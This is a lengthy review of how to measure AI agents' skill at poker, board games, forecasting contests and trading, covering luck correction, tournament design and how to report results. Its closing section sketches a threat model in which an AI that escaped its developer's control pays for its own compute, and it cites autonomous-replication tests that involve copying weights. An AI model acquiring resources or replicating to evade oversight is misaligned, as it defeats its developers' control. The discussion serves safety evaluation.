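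### How AIVAT subtracts luck

The evaluations of DeepStack and Pluribus both used AIVAT (action-informed value assessment tool), which subtracts an estimate of how much luck contributed from the chips a player won. The estimate requires the probability of each chance event and a value function, which predicts how many chips a player can expect to win from a given position.

Suppose a program is playing a person, and the next shared card is equally likely to be red or black. The value function estimates that the program will win 3 chips on average after a red card and lose 2 after a black one, so its expected winnings before the card is dealt are 0.5 chips. If the card is red, the program has been lucky by 3 − 0.5 = 2.5 chips.

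The program acts next. Good poker players choose partly at random so that opponents can't work out their cards, and in this position the program bets 80% of the time and checks (passes without betting) 20% of the time. The value function estimates that betting is worth +3.5 chips and checking +1, so the average is 0.8 × 3.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 3. The program bets, which is worth 0.5 chips more than the average, and that difference is luck. The person calls, and the program wins 6 chips.

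| Step | Chips |
|---|---|
| Chips won | +6.0 |
| Subtract the luck of the card | −2.5 |
| Subtract the luck of the program's own choice | −0.5 |
| Adjusted result | +3.0 |

The 3 chips that remain still include some luck, because AIVAT can't correct for the person's choices without knowing their probabilities.

AIVAT also averages over the private cards the program could have held. Suppose the program has a strong hand three times out of four when it bets a certain way, and is bluffing otherwise. The person calls without knowing which hand it has. If the program wins 6 chips with the strong hand and loses 6 with the bluff, AIVAT counts the result as 0.75 × 6 − 0.25 × 6 = +3 chips, whichever hand the program held.

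The corrections average to zero over many hands. In the example, a red card subtracts 2.5 chips and a black card adds 2.5, and each happens half the time. Burch and colleagues prove that this holds for any value function that is fixed in advance, so the adjusted average is unbiased and a player can't raise it by changing their style to suit the method.

With good estimates, the method can detect skill that doesn't show in the results at all. DeepStack also played 28 matches that each continued until one player had all the chips, and it won 14 and lost 14. From the play within those matches, AIVAT estimated DeepStack's chance of winning a match at 59%, with a 95% interval of ±1.8 percentage points.

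### Duplicate deals

A simpler method is to play every deal twice with the seats swapped. Suppose an agent wins 40 big blinds with a pair of aces against a pair of kings, then loses only 25 when it holds the kings in the replay. Its average over the two hands is +7.5, which suggests that it played them better than its opponent did. The first hand alone would overstate the agent's skill, because most of the 40 big blinds came from being dealt aces.

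The AI company Softmax uses this method in a poker test for language models, playing both hands of a pair with the same shuffled deck. The method needs no value function or knowledge of anyone's strategy. But it removes only the luck of the deal, and it removes less of that luck when the players bet differently the second time.

The method is harder to use with people, who would recognise the cards when they came up again. The usual solution is for two teammates to play the two sides of each deal separately. A language model that starts every hand with no memory of earlier ones doesn't have this problem.

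### A poor value function can make things worse

Suppose the value function in the card example wrongly put the program's expected winnings after a red card at +13 chips instead of +3. The correction would then be 7.5 chips instead of 2.5. After the correction, hands with a red card would average 3 − 7.5 = −4.5 chips, and hands with a black card would average −2 + 7.5 = 5.5. The overall average would still be +0.5, so the method would remain unbiased. But the gap between red-card and black-card hands would grow from 5 chips to 10, so the adjusted results would be noisier than the original ones.

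*Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation* (Kim and Sandholm, 2026) reanalysed the 10,000 hands played by Pluribus, which Sandholm co-created. Kim and Sandholm didn't have the program's action probabilities, so they could correct only for luck in the cards. With a value function trained on just 1,000 hands at a time, the correction raised the standard error from 8.8 to 9.9 big blinds per 100 hands. Giving less weight to hands on which the value function was uncertain lowered it to 7.5, at the risk of a small bias.

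A value function fitted to the same hands it corrects is much more dangerous. Kim and Sandholm tuned one to make the results look as precise as possible, and all 14 players appeared to win by at least 200 big blinds per 100 hands. They can't all have won, because every chip one player wins is lost by another. Kim and Sandholm then tuned separate value functions to make each player look like a winner and the same player look like a loser, and both results were overwhelmingly statistically significant for all 14 players.

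The original Pluribus analysis didn't have this flaw, and Kim and Sandholm know of no published analysis that does. They advise fixing the value function before seeing the data. Outsiders can therefore trust an adjusted result only as much as they trust the record of when the value function was made.

### Language models against a superhuman program

GTO Wizard sells poker training software. Its program, GTO Wizard AI, approximates a Nash equilibrium, a strategy that no opponent can beat on average in a two-player game. In 2022 it beat Slumbot, the winner of the last annual computer poker championship, by 19.4 big blinds per 100 hands over 150,000 hands.

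In March 2026, the company's researchers published results for language models that had played 5,000 hands each against GTO Wizard AI. The models received a text description of each hand and had no calculators or other tools. The table shows some of the results, with 95% intervals calculated from the standard errors.

| Agent | Chips won | Adjusted for luck | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3, extra high reasoning | −26.3 | −16.0 | −22.0 to −10.1 |
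| GPT-5.4, extra high reasoning | +29.1 | −17.8 | −25.1 to −10.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +20.9 | −20.4 | −29.0 to −11.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −30.4 | −30.8 | −35.3 to −26.3 |
| Grok 4, high reasoning | −85.7 | −60.0 | −75.1 to −44.9 |
| Always fold | −63.1 | −64.6 | −67.9 to −61.2 |
| GPT-4 | −173.1 | −136.2 | −161.8 to −110.5 |
| Random legal actions | −301.7 | −284.9 | −314.4 to −255.3 |
| Always bet everything | −332.4 | −380.6 | −384.8 to −376.3 |

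*All figures are in big blinds per 100 hands.*

In raw chips, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 beat a superhuman program by several times a strong professional's usual margin. However, every model lost after the results were adjusted for luck.

The program that always folds is the most useful trivial baseline here. GPT-4 lost twice as much as it would have by folding every hand, but less than half as much as a random player, so a comparison with random play alone would suggest some skill. Grok 4's result can't be distinguished from always folding.

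The order of the top models is uncertain. GPT-5.3 lost 1.8 fewer big blinds per 100 hands than GPT-5.4, but the standard error of that difference is 4.8. By the sample-size rule used earlier, detecting a true gap of that size with 80% power would take about 280,000 hands per model. That would cost about $165,000 for the two models at the prices the researchers paid. Five thousand hands are enough, however, to show that GPT-5.3 is better than Gemini 3.1 Pro.

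Provost and colleagues summarize their results with error margins of one standard error for some models and 1.96 standard errors for others, which makes the models harder to compare. GPT-5.3's result looks almost three times as precise as Claude Opus 4.6's, but their standard errors are 3.0 and 4.4.

Some of the models' losses came from misreading their cards. GPT-5.3 got the suits of its hand wrong about 2% of the time, for example by treating a queen and nine of different suits as if they matched.

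Predictable play is a more serious weakness, but it barely affects the scores because GTO Wizard AI doesn't adapt to its opponents. In rock-paper-scissors, someone who always plays rock breaks even against a random opponent but loses every round to one who notices the pattern. When GPT-5.3 faced an opening raise, it raised again only with its very best hands, so an observant opponent would know when to fold. The benchmark therefore probably overrates how well the models would do against a strong player who studied them.

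### Adding rules written by experts

*PokerSkill* (Li, Wang and Huang, 2026) presents the strongest language-model poker agent in these tests. Before each decision, ordinary software works out the strength of the hand, the type of shared cards and what the betting so far implies. It then looks up advice that expert players wrote for that situation and gives the language model a short list of sensible actions. The software doesn't search ahead or calculate an equilibrium during play.

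Each agent played at least 5,000 hands against GTO Wizard AI, with AIVAT.

| Agent | Big blinds per 100 hands | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 with the rules | −5.7 | 2.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 with the rules | −8.0 | 2.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 with the rules | −8.7 | 6.4 |
| The rules without a language model | −13.2 | 1.9 |
| GPT-5.5 without the rules | −13.2 | 2.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 without the rules | −17.0 | 2.8 |

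The fourth row is the most important baseline. In it, the software took the first action on its list without using a language model, and did as well as GPT-5.5 alone. Adding GPT-5.5 to the rules improved the result by 7.5 big blinds per 100 hands, or 2.6 standard errors, which remains significant after a Bonferroni correction for the three models. Adding either Claude model improved the result by at most 1.5 standard errors. Only GPT-5.5 therefore clearly improved on the rules, and a better way of choosing from the list without a language model might close some of that gap.

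The paper's title says that language models can play "expert-level" poker, which goes further than the results. Even the best agent lost to GTO Wizard AI by 2.7 standard errors. Li, Wang and Huang also compare their agents with Slumbot, which lost 19.4 big blinds per 100 hands to the same opponent, but they acknowledge that this comparison is indirect. An agent that loses less to a third player could still lose a direct match, and Slumbot's result dates from 2022, when GTO Wizard AI may have been a different program.

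### When can a test stop?

GPT-5.5 with the rules costs about $0.30 a hand, so testers want to stop as soon as the answer is clear. *AV-AIVAT* (Li, Chen and Huang, 2026) combines AIVAT with the anytime-valid interval described earlier, which remains valid however often the tester checks it. The value function can keep learning during the test, but only from earlier hands, so no hand influences its own correction.

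On 71,439 hands from 15 language-model agents, AIVAT reduced the variance of the results by a factor of 54 in the median case. A tester using raw chip counts needed 74 times as many hands as one using AIVAT to estimate an agent's result to within one big blind per hand.

That target is much too loose for ranking good agents. One big blind per hand is 100 big blinds per 100 hands, and the top models in the GTO Wizard tests are only a few big blinds per 100 hands apart. The median agent needed 57 hands to reach a precision of 50 big blinds per 100 hands. Ten times the precision takes about 100 times the data, so a precision of 5 would need roughly 6,000 hands, at least as many as testers already use.

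The stopping rule is more valuable for preventing false claims. Li, Chen and Huang simulated a leaderboard on which entrants watched an ordinary 95% interval and stopped at the first favourable moment. Entrants with no advantage claimed one 61% of the time. Rechecking the claims with the anytime-valid interval overturned nearly all of them. Testers who continued under the new rule detected a true advantage of 10 big blinds per 100 hands within 5,000 hands in 81% of cases.

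The practical version of the new rule is only approximately valid, and its false-positive rate on luck-adjusted poker results averaged 12.4% instead of the intended 5%. A stricter version almost never gave a false positive, but it has to allow for the most extreme result a hand could produce, so AIVAT saved little time with it.

### Can public contests rank the models?

Nine language models played poker for five days in 2025 in PokerBattle, a contest built by the developer Max Pavlov. Each started with $100,000 in play money at tables with blinds of $10 and $20, according to tbreak's *OpenAI o3 wins AI poker tournament*. Headline writers treated the winner as the best player, as in TechRadar's *OpenAI beats Google, Meta, and Grok in all-AI poker tournament*. FeedBagel's *AI Poker Tournament Results* gives the profits of the top three over 3,799 hands each.

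| Model | Profit | Big blinds per 100 hands |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | $36,691 | 48.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $33,641 | 44.3 |
| Grok | $28,796 | 37.9 |

The Pluribus match also had several players at a table, so it offers a way to estimate how much luck affects such results. If luck had about as large an effect in PokerBattle, each model's result has a standard error of about 14 big blinds per 100 hands. The gap of 4 between first and second is then about a fifth of its own standard error. Confirming a true gap of 4 would take around 750,000 hands. The language models probably played more wildly than Pluribus and its opponents, which would make the uncertainty larger.

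The last-place result is more informative. Meta's Llama 4 lost its entire $100,000, or about 130 big blinds per 100 hands if it played every hand, and luck alone could hardly explain that. Its loss almost exactly equaled the combined profits of the top three. A model in this contest could have made a lot of money just by playing reasonably against one very weak opponent.

Vals AI's *Poker Agent* uses more hands, ranking 17 models on 20,000 hands at ten-seat tables, with GPT-5.2 first. If the models shared the seats equally, each played about 11,800 hands. By the same estimate, the standard error of each model's win rate would be about 8 big blinds per 100 hands, which is more than a strong professional usually wins.

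*Poker Arena* (2026) had seven models play 50 sessions of 1,000 hands. Claude Opus 4.6 won the most chips and finished first in 14 sessions. If all seven had an equal chance in each session, a given model would finish first in 14 or more about 0.9% of the time, and at least one of the seven would do so about 6% of the time. This hints at skill, though a model that takes big risks would also finish first unusually often. Claude ranked only fifth on the average of nine measures of poker reasoning. The paper treats this as a sign that a single score misranks the models, but the rankings could also differ because chip counts are noisy or because the reasoning measures have little to do with winning.

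At Google's Game Arena poker event in February 2026, the top eight models played a livestreamed knockout, but the final ranking came from a separate leaderboard, according to Kelly (2026) in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*. The platform's first event, in chess, used a similar arrangement, with more than a hundred matches between every pair of models, according to Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence*.

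The poker ranking seems to have used far more hands than PokerBattle. *Gaming tournament going on between AI versions* (Big Al, 2026) quotes an interview title that puts the total at 900,000. If ten models had shared those hands equally in two-player games, each would have played 180,000. If results varied as much per hand as in DeepStack's matches, and were not adjusted for luck, the standard error of each model's win rate would still be about 5.6 big blinds per 100 hands. The ranking could then separate strong models from weak ones, but separating closely ranked models would require AIVAT or duplicate deals.

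### Board games

Modern board games combine long-term planning with chance and hidden information. *A Unified Arena for LLM Agents across Diverse Eurogames* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, October 2026), described earlier, covers ten of them, including Splendor, Wingspan and Ark Nova. A player's score is the share of opponents it finishes ahead of, with half credit for ties. In a three-player match, first place scores 100%, second 50% and third 0%, and the average over all players is always 50%.

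The three programs without a language model each played 60 matches, six per game. Random play scored 0.8%, which means it finished last almost every time, so beating it on these games is very weak evidence of skill.

The search program, which averaged 44.6%, is a much tougher baseline, but its strength varied greatly by game.

| Game | Search program's score |
|---|---|
| Brass: Birmingham | 83.3% |
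| Azul | 75.0% |
| Harmonies | 70.8% |
| Splendor | 66.7% |
| Century: Spice Road | 66.7% |
| The Castles of Burgundy | 41.7% |
| Carcassonne | 16.7% |
| 7 Wonders | 16.7% |
| Ark Nova | 8.3% |
| Wingspan | 0.0% |

Six matches are too few to estimate any one of these scores well, because the standard error would be about 17 points for a player as good as its opponents. But such a player would finish last in all six Wingspan matches only about once in 700 tries, so the program is probably weaker than its opponents at Wingspan. Over all 60 matches, the standard error is at most about 5 points, so the overall score of 44.6% is consistent with the program being as good as its opponents on average.

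The 12 language-model agents scored between 16.0% and 75.6% in a separate set of 480 matches against each other. The two best both used GPT-5.6 Sol, with different software around it, and were 0.2 points apart (95% interval −8.6 to 9.3). The agents' scores aren't directly comparable with the search program's because they faced different opponents. The scores still suggest that the best agents are stronger than the search program, while the weakest may be little better than the program that rated moves by a fixed list, which scored 10.0%.

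Chance also affects some of these games more than others. Zhang and colleagues repeatedly split the 48 matches of each game into two random halves and compared the resulting rankings. The average rank correlation was 0.69 in Ark Nova and only 0.18 in Splendor, so 24 matches are weak evidence of who is better at Splendor.

The arena had no human players and no programs built for a particular game. Such a program might be far stronger than a general search limited to about a thousand simulations per move.

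### How strong were the opponents?

Cicero, a program Meta introduced in 2022 to play Diplomacy, shows how much a result against people can depend on which people are included in the comparison. In Diplomacy, seven players negotiate in private and then reveal their moves at the same time. The game has no dice or cards, but players don't know who will keep their promises. Cicero combined a language model with a separate planning system.

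Meta's researchers reported in *Science* that Cicero played 40 games in an anonymous online league and had more than twice the human players' average score. It ranked in the top 10% of those who had played more than one game, and second among the 19 who had played at least five. The first group includes people with only two games, whose averages are mostly luck, while the second is a small group of keen regulars. The league was open to hobby players, so the result is good evidence that Cicero could beat amateurs, but not that it could beat the world's best.

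Professionals also vary in skill. A poker player who folds every hand loses at most 75 big blinds per 100 hands, because the player alternates between forced bets of half a big blind and one big blind. DeepStack's professional opponents lost 48.6, about two-thirds as much. Libratus's opponents, who specialised in the two-player game, lost only 14.7. Libratus's win was therefore the greater achievement, even though DeepStack won by a much larger margin.

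GPT-5.3's loss of 16.0 to GTO Wizard AI is close to what those specialists lost to Libratus. This doesn't show that language models had reached professional level by early 2026, because the opponents were different programs, and specialists would adapt to the models' predictable play in a way that GTO Wizard AI does not. OpenAI's models went from a loss of 136.2 to one of 16.0 in under three years, and the poker tests don't include the strongest models released since.

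A direct match between a language model and a person would settle the question, but it would be expensive. AIVAT works so well against GTO Wizard AI because that program's action probabilities are known, and in this match neither player's would be. Correcting only for the cards reduced the standard deviation by about 18% in one of Burch and colleagues' tests, which would still leave about 20 big blinds per two-player hand. Detecting an edge of 15 big blinds per 100 hands would then take about 140,000 hands, slightly more than Libratus played, and an edge of 5 would take about 1.3 million. Duplicate deals would reduce these numbers, as would asking the model for the same decision many times to estimate its probabilities, though each repeat would add to the cost.

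## How should a tournament be run so that its ranking means something?

The statistician David Aldous showed in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (2019) that the winner of a large forecasting tournament is often not one of its best entrants. Prizes make this problem worse by encouraging entrants to take risks. Better rules can fix much of it, though each has drawbacks.

### The prediction tournament paradox

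Aldous simulated a tournament with 100 yes-or-no questions whose true probabilities ranged from 5% to 95%. Each contestant had a typical error, such as 10 percentage points, and each of their forecasts was too high or too low by that amount, at random. The contestant with the lowest total squared error won.

In Aldous's pairwise comparisons, the more accurate contestant usually won. A perfect forecaster beat one with a 10-point error 87% of the time and one with a 20-point error 99% of the time. Aldous then entered 300 contestants in a tournament, with typical errors spread evenly from 0 to 30 points. The winner was most often around the 100th most accurate contestant, with an error of about 10 points, and the few most accurate contestants never won.

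If every event has a true probability of 50%, a perfect forecaster always answers 50% and scores exactly 25 over 100 questions. Someone who answers 40% or 60% at random scores 0.16 on a question when the answer leans the right way and 0.36 when it leans the wrong way. That forecaster averages 26, one point worse, but luck typically moves the total by a point in either direction. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) puts the chance that such a forecaster beats the perfect one at 16%. If 20 of them enter, the chance that at least one beats the perfect forecaster is 1 − 0.84^20 ≈ 97%.

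The most accurate contestants can't get lucky in this way. Their forecasts are nearly identical, so they all get about the same score, as if they were a single contestant.

Longer tournaments help because the total penalty for an error grows in proportion to the number of questions, while the effect of luck grows only with the square root of that number. Over 400 questions, the forecaster with the 10-point error has a 2% chance of beating the perfect one, but at least one of the 20 would still do so about a third of the time.

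The paradox is strongest when some contestants are almost perfect. When Aldous raised the range of errors to 15–45 points, accurate contestants won more often than inaccurate ones, though the very best still won less often than one might expect. The simulations assume that contestants make independent errors, but people who read the same evidence tend to be wrong in the same direction, which leaves fewer separate chances for a lucky score. AI agents built on the same few models probably share even more of their errors.

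Real tournaments have also identified lasting skill. Aldous quotes a 2015 study in which superforecasters, the top 2% of forecasters in one year's tournament, stayed accurate for two more years and hundreds of questions. That would be very unlikely if their first results had been pure luck. But the organisers selected a group, and tournament results identify a strong group much more reliably than they identify its best member.

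### Prizes reward risk

Suppose ten traders have no skill and the same average return. Nine have yearly returns with a standard deviation of 10%, while the tenth takes bigger risks and has a standard deviation of 30%. If returns are normally distributed, the risky trader finishes first about 31% of the time, compared with 10% if all ten took the same risk. The risky trader also finishes last about 31% of the time, but if only first place wins a prize, finishing last is no worse than finishing second.

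Taking risks can raise a trader's chance of winning even if it lowers the average return. If the risky trader's average return were five points lower than everyone else's, the chance of winning would still be about 26%. It would fall to 10% only if the gap were about 24 points.

Ranking these traders by Sharpe ratio, which adjusts for risk, would give each of them an equal chance again. But entrants may then switch to the insurer-like strategies described earlier, whose rare disasters are unlikely to happen during a short contest.

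Forecasters have a similar incentive to exaggerate. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two forecasters, one of whom believes an event has an 80% chance of happening and the other 90%. If both answer honestly, the first forecaster wins only if the event doesn't happen, which he thinks is 20% likely. If he answers 95% instead, he wins if the event happens, which he thinks is 80% likely. The exaggeration makes his expected Brier score worse by (0.95 − 0.80)² = 0.0225, but the prize depends only on who comes first.

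Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007) analysed this problem as a game between two forecasters who care partly about their scores and partly about beating each other. According to Witkowski and colleagues, the paper found that forecasters who care about rank typically want to report more extreme probabilities than they believe. The temptation grows near the end of a tournament, when someone in second or third place has little to lose by gambling on the last few questions.

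Some contestants do this deliberately. In 2017, Andrew Landgraf won a contest on the data-science site Kaggle to predict US college basketball games. Landgraf modelled the games and the other contestants' likely submissions, then searched for the entry with the best chance of a prize. A developer can tune an AI agent in the same way.

### A lottery that rewards honesty

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest can always give forecasters a strict reason to be honest if it picks the winner without any randomness. Their solution is a lottery in which better forecasts earn a better chance of the prize. With n forecasters and one event, each forecaster's chance is

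1/n + (1/n) × (own score − average score of the others)

where the score is 1 minus the squared error. In the example above, the first forecaster expects a 50.5% chance of winning by honestly answering 80%, but only 49.4% by answering 95%.

The lottery often gives the prize to someone other than the best forecaster. With n contestants, the best forecaster's chance of winning can never exceed 2/n, which is 20% for ten contestants and less than 1% for 300.

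A second version holds a separate lottery for each event and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. As the number of events grows, the best forecaster becomes almost certain to win, but the events have to be independent and the number required can be huge. Suppose one forecaster's Brier score is better than another's by 0.01, and the paired differences have the standard deviation of 0.15 used earlier. Putting the better forecaster first 80% of the time takes about 160 questions when comparing average scores and about 7,100 with the lotteries.

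The method also needs a score with a worst possible value, so it doesn't work with the logarithmic score used in Metaculus's comparisons of professionals and bots.

A simpler solution is to pay every entrant according to their score, which also rewards honest forecasts. Witkowski and colleagues point out that a single large prize attracts more attention and is easier to pay out. But for a test meant to measure ability, honest forecasts probably matter more than publicity.

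### The Metaculus Cup

The Metaculus Cup is the best-known contest in which bots and the public compete. It has three seasons a year, each lasting four months, with about four new questions a week, according to *The Metaculus Cup Series Is Live, $5,000 Prize Pool* (christian, 2025). Bots can enter, but Metaculus (2026) doesn't let them win prizes.

The spring 2026 Cup had about fifty questions. According to Astral Codex Ten, people came first and second and an AI from the company Preseen came third. De Neufville, who works with Preseen, reports that on 20 August, with the summer Cup still running, a bot led and bots held five of the top ten places.

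Fifty questions are very few for a ranking. In Aldous's model, a forecaster with a 5-point error beats one with a 10-point error 77% of the time over 100 questions, but about 70% of the time over 50.

The lead in August was also small, with the first-placed bot on 661 points and the person in second on 621. In Metaculus's bot tournament that spring, the winner's score had a standard deviation of about 32 points per question. If Cup scores vary as much, luck typically moves a total over fifty questions by about 230 points. Because the two answered the same questions, some of that luck cancels out, but nearly all of it would have to cancel for a 40-point lead to be significant.

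A high placing for one bot is less surprising when several bots are in the contest. If 54 equally good contestants included five bots, at least one bot would finish in the top three about a quarter of the time.

The size of the field can mislead too. Metaculus' *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026) reports that one of the company's own bots came 33rd out of 1,130 in the spring Cup, in the top 3%. But only 54 contestants forecast on more than three-quarters of the questions, and the bot came 33rd among them as well, so most of the contestants it beat had skipped at least a quarter of the questions.

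Comparing seasons gives a better idea of how much the rankings reflect skill. Four of the spring top ten, two people and two bots, were also in the top ten partway through summer, while a Preseen bot that had done well in spring had fallen to 40th. If the same 54 equally good contestants had played both seasons, we would expect about two repeats, and four or more about 7% of the time, so the result is only weak evidence of lasting skill among the leaders.

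The Cup also mixes human and machine forecasting. Metaculus encourages entrants to check the community's forecasts, so a bot may score well partly by following them. Metaculus (2025) also lets people use AI tools as long as the final forecasts reflect their own decisions. The 2026 results are good evidence that the best bots can compete with keen human forecasters who may have AI help, but they can't show that any bot is better than the best people.

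### Which questions to ask, and when

Contestants should answer the same questions at the same time, so that nobody gets easier questions or more recent news. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest 2026* ranks people on the forecasts they had in place at one deadline in January. This is fair, but it shuts out latecomers and doesn't measure skill at updating a forecast. The Cup averages scores over time instead, which rewards updating and so favours a bot that can check the news every hour over a person who can't. That advantage may come from diligence more than judgment.

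Human forecasts should stay hidden from the bots until the questions close, as they do in Metaculus's comparisons with professionals. However, the test then can't show whether a bot improves on what people already think. Organisers can't hide a public market price, but they can enter it or the crowd's median as a contestant to show what copying would have scored.

A fixed end date prevents organisers from stopping when it suits them, but it rules out questions about the distant future. It also makes interim tables misleading. One question in the spring bot tournament was whether OpenAI would file to go public before 15 March. This question could resolve as yes at any time before the deadline, but could resolve as no only once the deadline arrived. A table published in February would therefore count such questions only if the answer was yes, which favours forecasters who give high probabilities.

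### Who enters, and how often

Baseline agents should compete in the tournament alongside the other entrants. In early 2025, the winner of the Metaculus tournament was one of Metaculus's own bots, which use different models with the same prompt, so a high placing was little evidence that a developer's special software helped. In spring 2026, Metaculus entered more than sixty of these bots and none reached the top ten, so the best developers now seem to add something that a plain prompt lacks.

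Baseline bots cost money to run, and if entrants are scored against each other, many weak bots make everyone else look better. Metaculus also ranks its own bots in a separate table, which makes the models easier to compare. For trading contests, organisers can simulate thousands of random traders from recorded prices at almost no cost.

Each model should run several times, even though ten runs cost ten times as much as one, because a single run may be lucky. The report should give the average score across runs, not the best one. The median of five forecasts is usually more accurate than a single forecast, so scoring the median tests a stronger system. The report should make clear whether its scores are for single forecasts or combined ones.

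Each developer should declare one official entry before the start. In a field of 105 equally good bots, a developer with five of them has a 4.8% chance of winning, compared with 1% for a developer with one. Metaculus' *AI Forecasting Benchmark Series* allows one prize-eligible bot per user and requires developers to share their code or a description. With this limit, developers can't test as many ideas in public, but they could still enter extra bots for practice as long as those don't count. The limit is hard to enforce when developers have several accounts. Two bots with Preseen's name came second and fifth in the spring 2026 tournament.

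Organisers also need to decide whether entries can change during the contest. In 2024, Metaculus let developers improve their bots but treated tuning a bot on open questions as human involvement. Updates keep a bot from falling behind over four months, but the result then reflects the developer's work as well as the models used, so a claim about a particular model needs a version that stays fixed throughout the contest.

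### Missed questions and retests

The rule for missed questions can change a bot's rank a lot. In the individual table of bots and professionals in spring 2026, the bot Preseen-Chestnut averaged 23.2 points per question, the fifth-best average. But Metaculus ranks by total score, and the bot answered only 71 of the 99 questions, so it came 15th.

Ranking bots by average score would reward those that skip hard questions or get lucky on a few. Ranking by total score discourages both, but it combines a bot's accuracy with how reliably it answers. Another option is to replace each missing forecast with a baseline, such as the crowd's median. Every bot is then scored on every question, but a bot could skip questions on purpose to get a good forecast without making one. Organisers should announce their rule in advance and report how many questions each bot missed.

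Finalists should face a second round on new questions, and only that round should count towards claims about skill. Metaculus already does something similar by picking its bot team on questions that the professionals don't answer. A full second round doubles the length of the test, and developers may have replaced their models by the end. Metaculus also runs a fast contest called MiniBench every two weeks (Metaculus, *FutureEval*, 2026). Short contests like this could speed up a retest, though questions that resolve quickly may need different skills.

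### The people on the other side

A claim that an AI system matches humans depends on which humans took part. *STREAM (ChemBio)* also asks developers to report the participants' qualifications and the resources they could use. If the human and AI scores are summarized differently, such as a median for one and a mean for the other, developers should explain why. If there was no human baseline, they should explain why one wasn't feasible or appropriate and offer another point of reference. The standard covers chemical and biological tests, but these requests apply equally well to forecasting and trading.

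Recruitment matters most. Metaculus chooses its professionals by hand, while anyone can join the Cup. But most Cup entrants answer few questions, and those who keep going are probably keener and better than the rest. The average of all 1,130 entrants would therefore be a weak baseline, while that of the 54 regulars would be fairly strong.

Pay affects effort as well as honesty. In 2025 the Cup offered $3,500 per season for accurate forecasts. If the spring 2026 prize was the same, it averaged about $65 for each of the 54 regulars for four months of work. Developers in the spring 2026 bot tournament competed for $50,000. A flat fee would remove the incentive to gamble but also much of the reason to try hard. Adding a bonus based on each person's own score is better, though more expensive.

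Organisers should compare teams with teams and individuals with individuals. In spring 2026 the best single bot trailed the team of ten professionals by 4.5 points per question, while teams of two to ten bots trailed by about two. Some of the single bot's deficit may come from competing alone, although the data are too noisy to be sure. Larger teams don't always do better. Wilson reports that in summer the ten best bots almost matched the professionals, but a team of all 274 bots trailed them by 12 points.

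Comparing AI systems with human forecasters means something different if the humans can use AI tools. Metaculus cites a study of 991 people whose forecasts were 24–28% more accurate with help from GPT-4 Turbo. A test against unaided people shows whether an AI system could replace them, while a test against people with AI help shows whether human forecasters still add anything. Running both tests takes twice as many people, and it is hard to stop unaided forecasters from using a chatbot at home.

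The number of people needed depends on how much they differ. The ten professionals in spring 2026 had average scores between 18.6 and 25.3 points, with a standard deviation of 1.9. The 95% interval for each person extended about six to eight points on either side. Extra questions would therefore have improved this baseline more than extra professionals. The number of people matters more when they come from the public, whose abilities vary much more.

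### A template for reporting a result

Organisers should write most of the report before the contest starts. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed format for reporting AI tests, includes a pilot, calibrated baselines and a plan made before the test runs. It also covers held-out data and checks for contamination, gaming and the model's ability to detect that it is being tested.

The table shows a template filled in for an imaginary forecasting agent that came second out of 80. The interval for the agent's lead over the market price includes zero, so its developer could not use this result to claim that it beats the market.

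| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim, fixed in advance | The agent forecasts better than the market price |
| Entry | One declared entry, frozen on 1 March |
| Test | 400 questions on unrelated events, from 1 April to 31 July |
| Information | News search and market prices allowed; other entrants' forecasts hidden |
| Runs | Five per question, with the scores averaged |
| Missed questions | 12, filled in with the market price |
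| Lead over the market price | 0.012 in Brier score (95% interval −0.003 to 0.027) |
| Lead over base rates | 0.060 (95% interval 0.040 to 0.080) |
| Smallest lead the test could reliably detect | 0.021 |
| Human baseline | 12 professionals chosen for past accuracy, working alone without AI tools, paid a flat fee plus a bonus for their own score |
| Lead over the median professional forecast | 0.002 (95% interval −0.013 to 0.017) |
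| Other attempts | Three earlier versions, which came 10th, 14th and 30th in practice rounds |
| Retest | 400 new questions, starting on 1 September |

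## When should such results count in a dangerous-capability judgment?

Trading, forecasting and games are relevant to three abilities that could make an AI system dangerous: earning money to keep itself running, planning over long periods, and predicting what people will do. An agent that escaped its developer's control would have to pay for the computers it runs on. If it could also plan well and predict how people would react, it would be harder to stop.

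These results are only loosely linked to dangerous capabilities, though. Trading is one of the hardest ways to earn money, so an agent that fails at it might still make a living from something else. Poker rewards predicting an opponent, but only within fixed rules. A forecaster may be good at predicting elections without knowing how to influence one.

### What safety frameworks require of baselines

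Developers' frameworks give little guidance on interpreting noisy results. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets thresholds for biological and chemical, cybersecurity and self-improvement capabilities. Acquiring resources falls under autonomous replication, which OpenAI listed only as a research topic. Some of the thresholds include a baseline. In biology, for example, the threshold depends on how much a model helps novices compared with the tools available in 2021. But the framework doesn't specify a sample size, confidence level or statistical power.

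The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closer. It lists long-horizon planning, forecasting and strategising among the capabilities for developers to consider. Developers who sign it commit to rigorous and reproducible evaluations, to drawing out a model's full abilities, and to leaving a safety margin for errors in their assessments. They still choose the baseline and confidence level themselves.

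The UK government's AI Security Institute published *RepliBench*, a test of autonomous replication, in 2025. Its tasks include obtaining resources such as computing power, copying a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) and keeping the copies running. None of these three documents sets a threshold based on trading profits, forecasting scores or game results.

### A simulated vending machine

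The clearest attempt to connect a noisy score to a dangerous capability is *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), in which language models run a simulated vending machine. Backlund and Petersson, who founded the AI agent testing company Andon Labs, argue that the test measures the ability to acquire capital, which many hypothetical AI dangers would require.

Each agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day for the machine. It finds suppliers, orders stock by email, sets prices and collects the takings. The score is its final net worth, counting unsold stock at cost. Each model had five runs of up to 2,000 messages.

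| | Average net worth | Worst run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 |
| One person, one run | $844 | $844 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 |
| GPT-4o mini | $582 | $421 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | $572 | $476 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | $264 |
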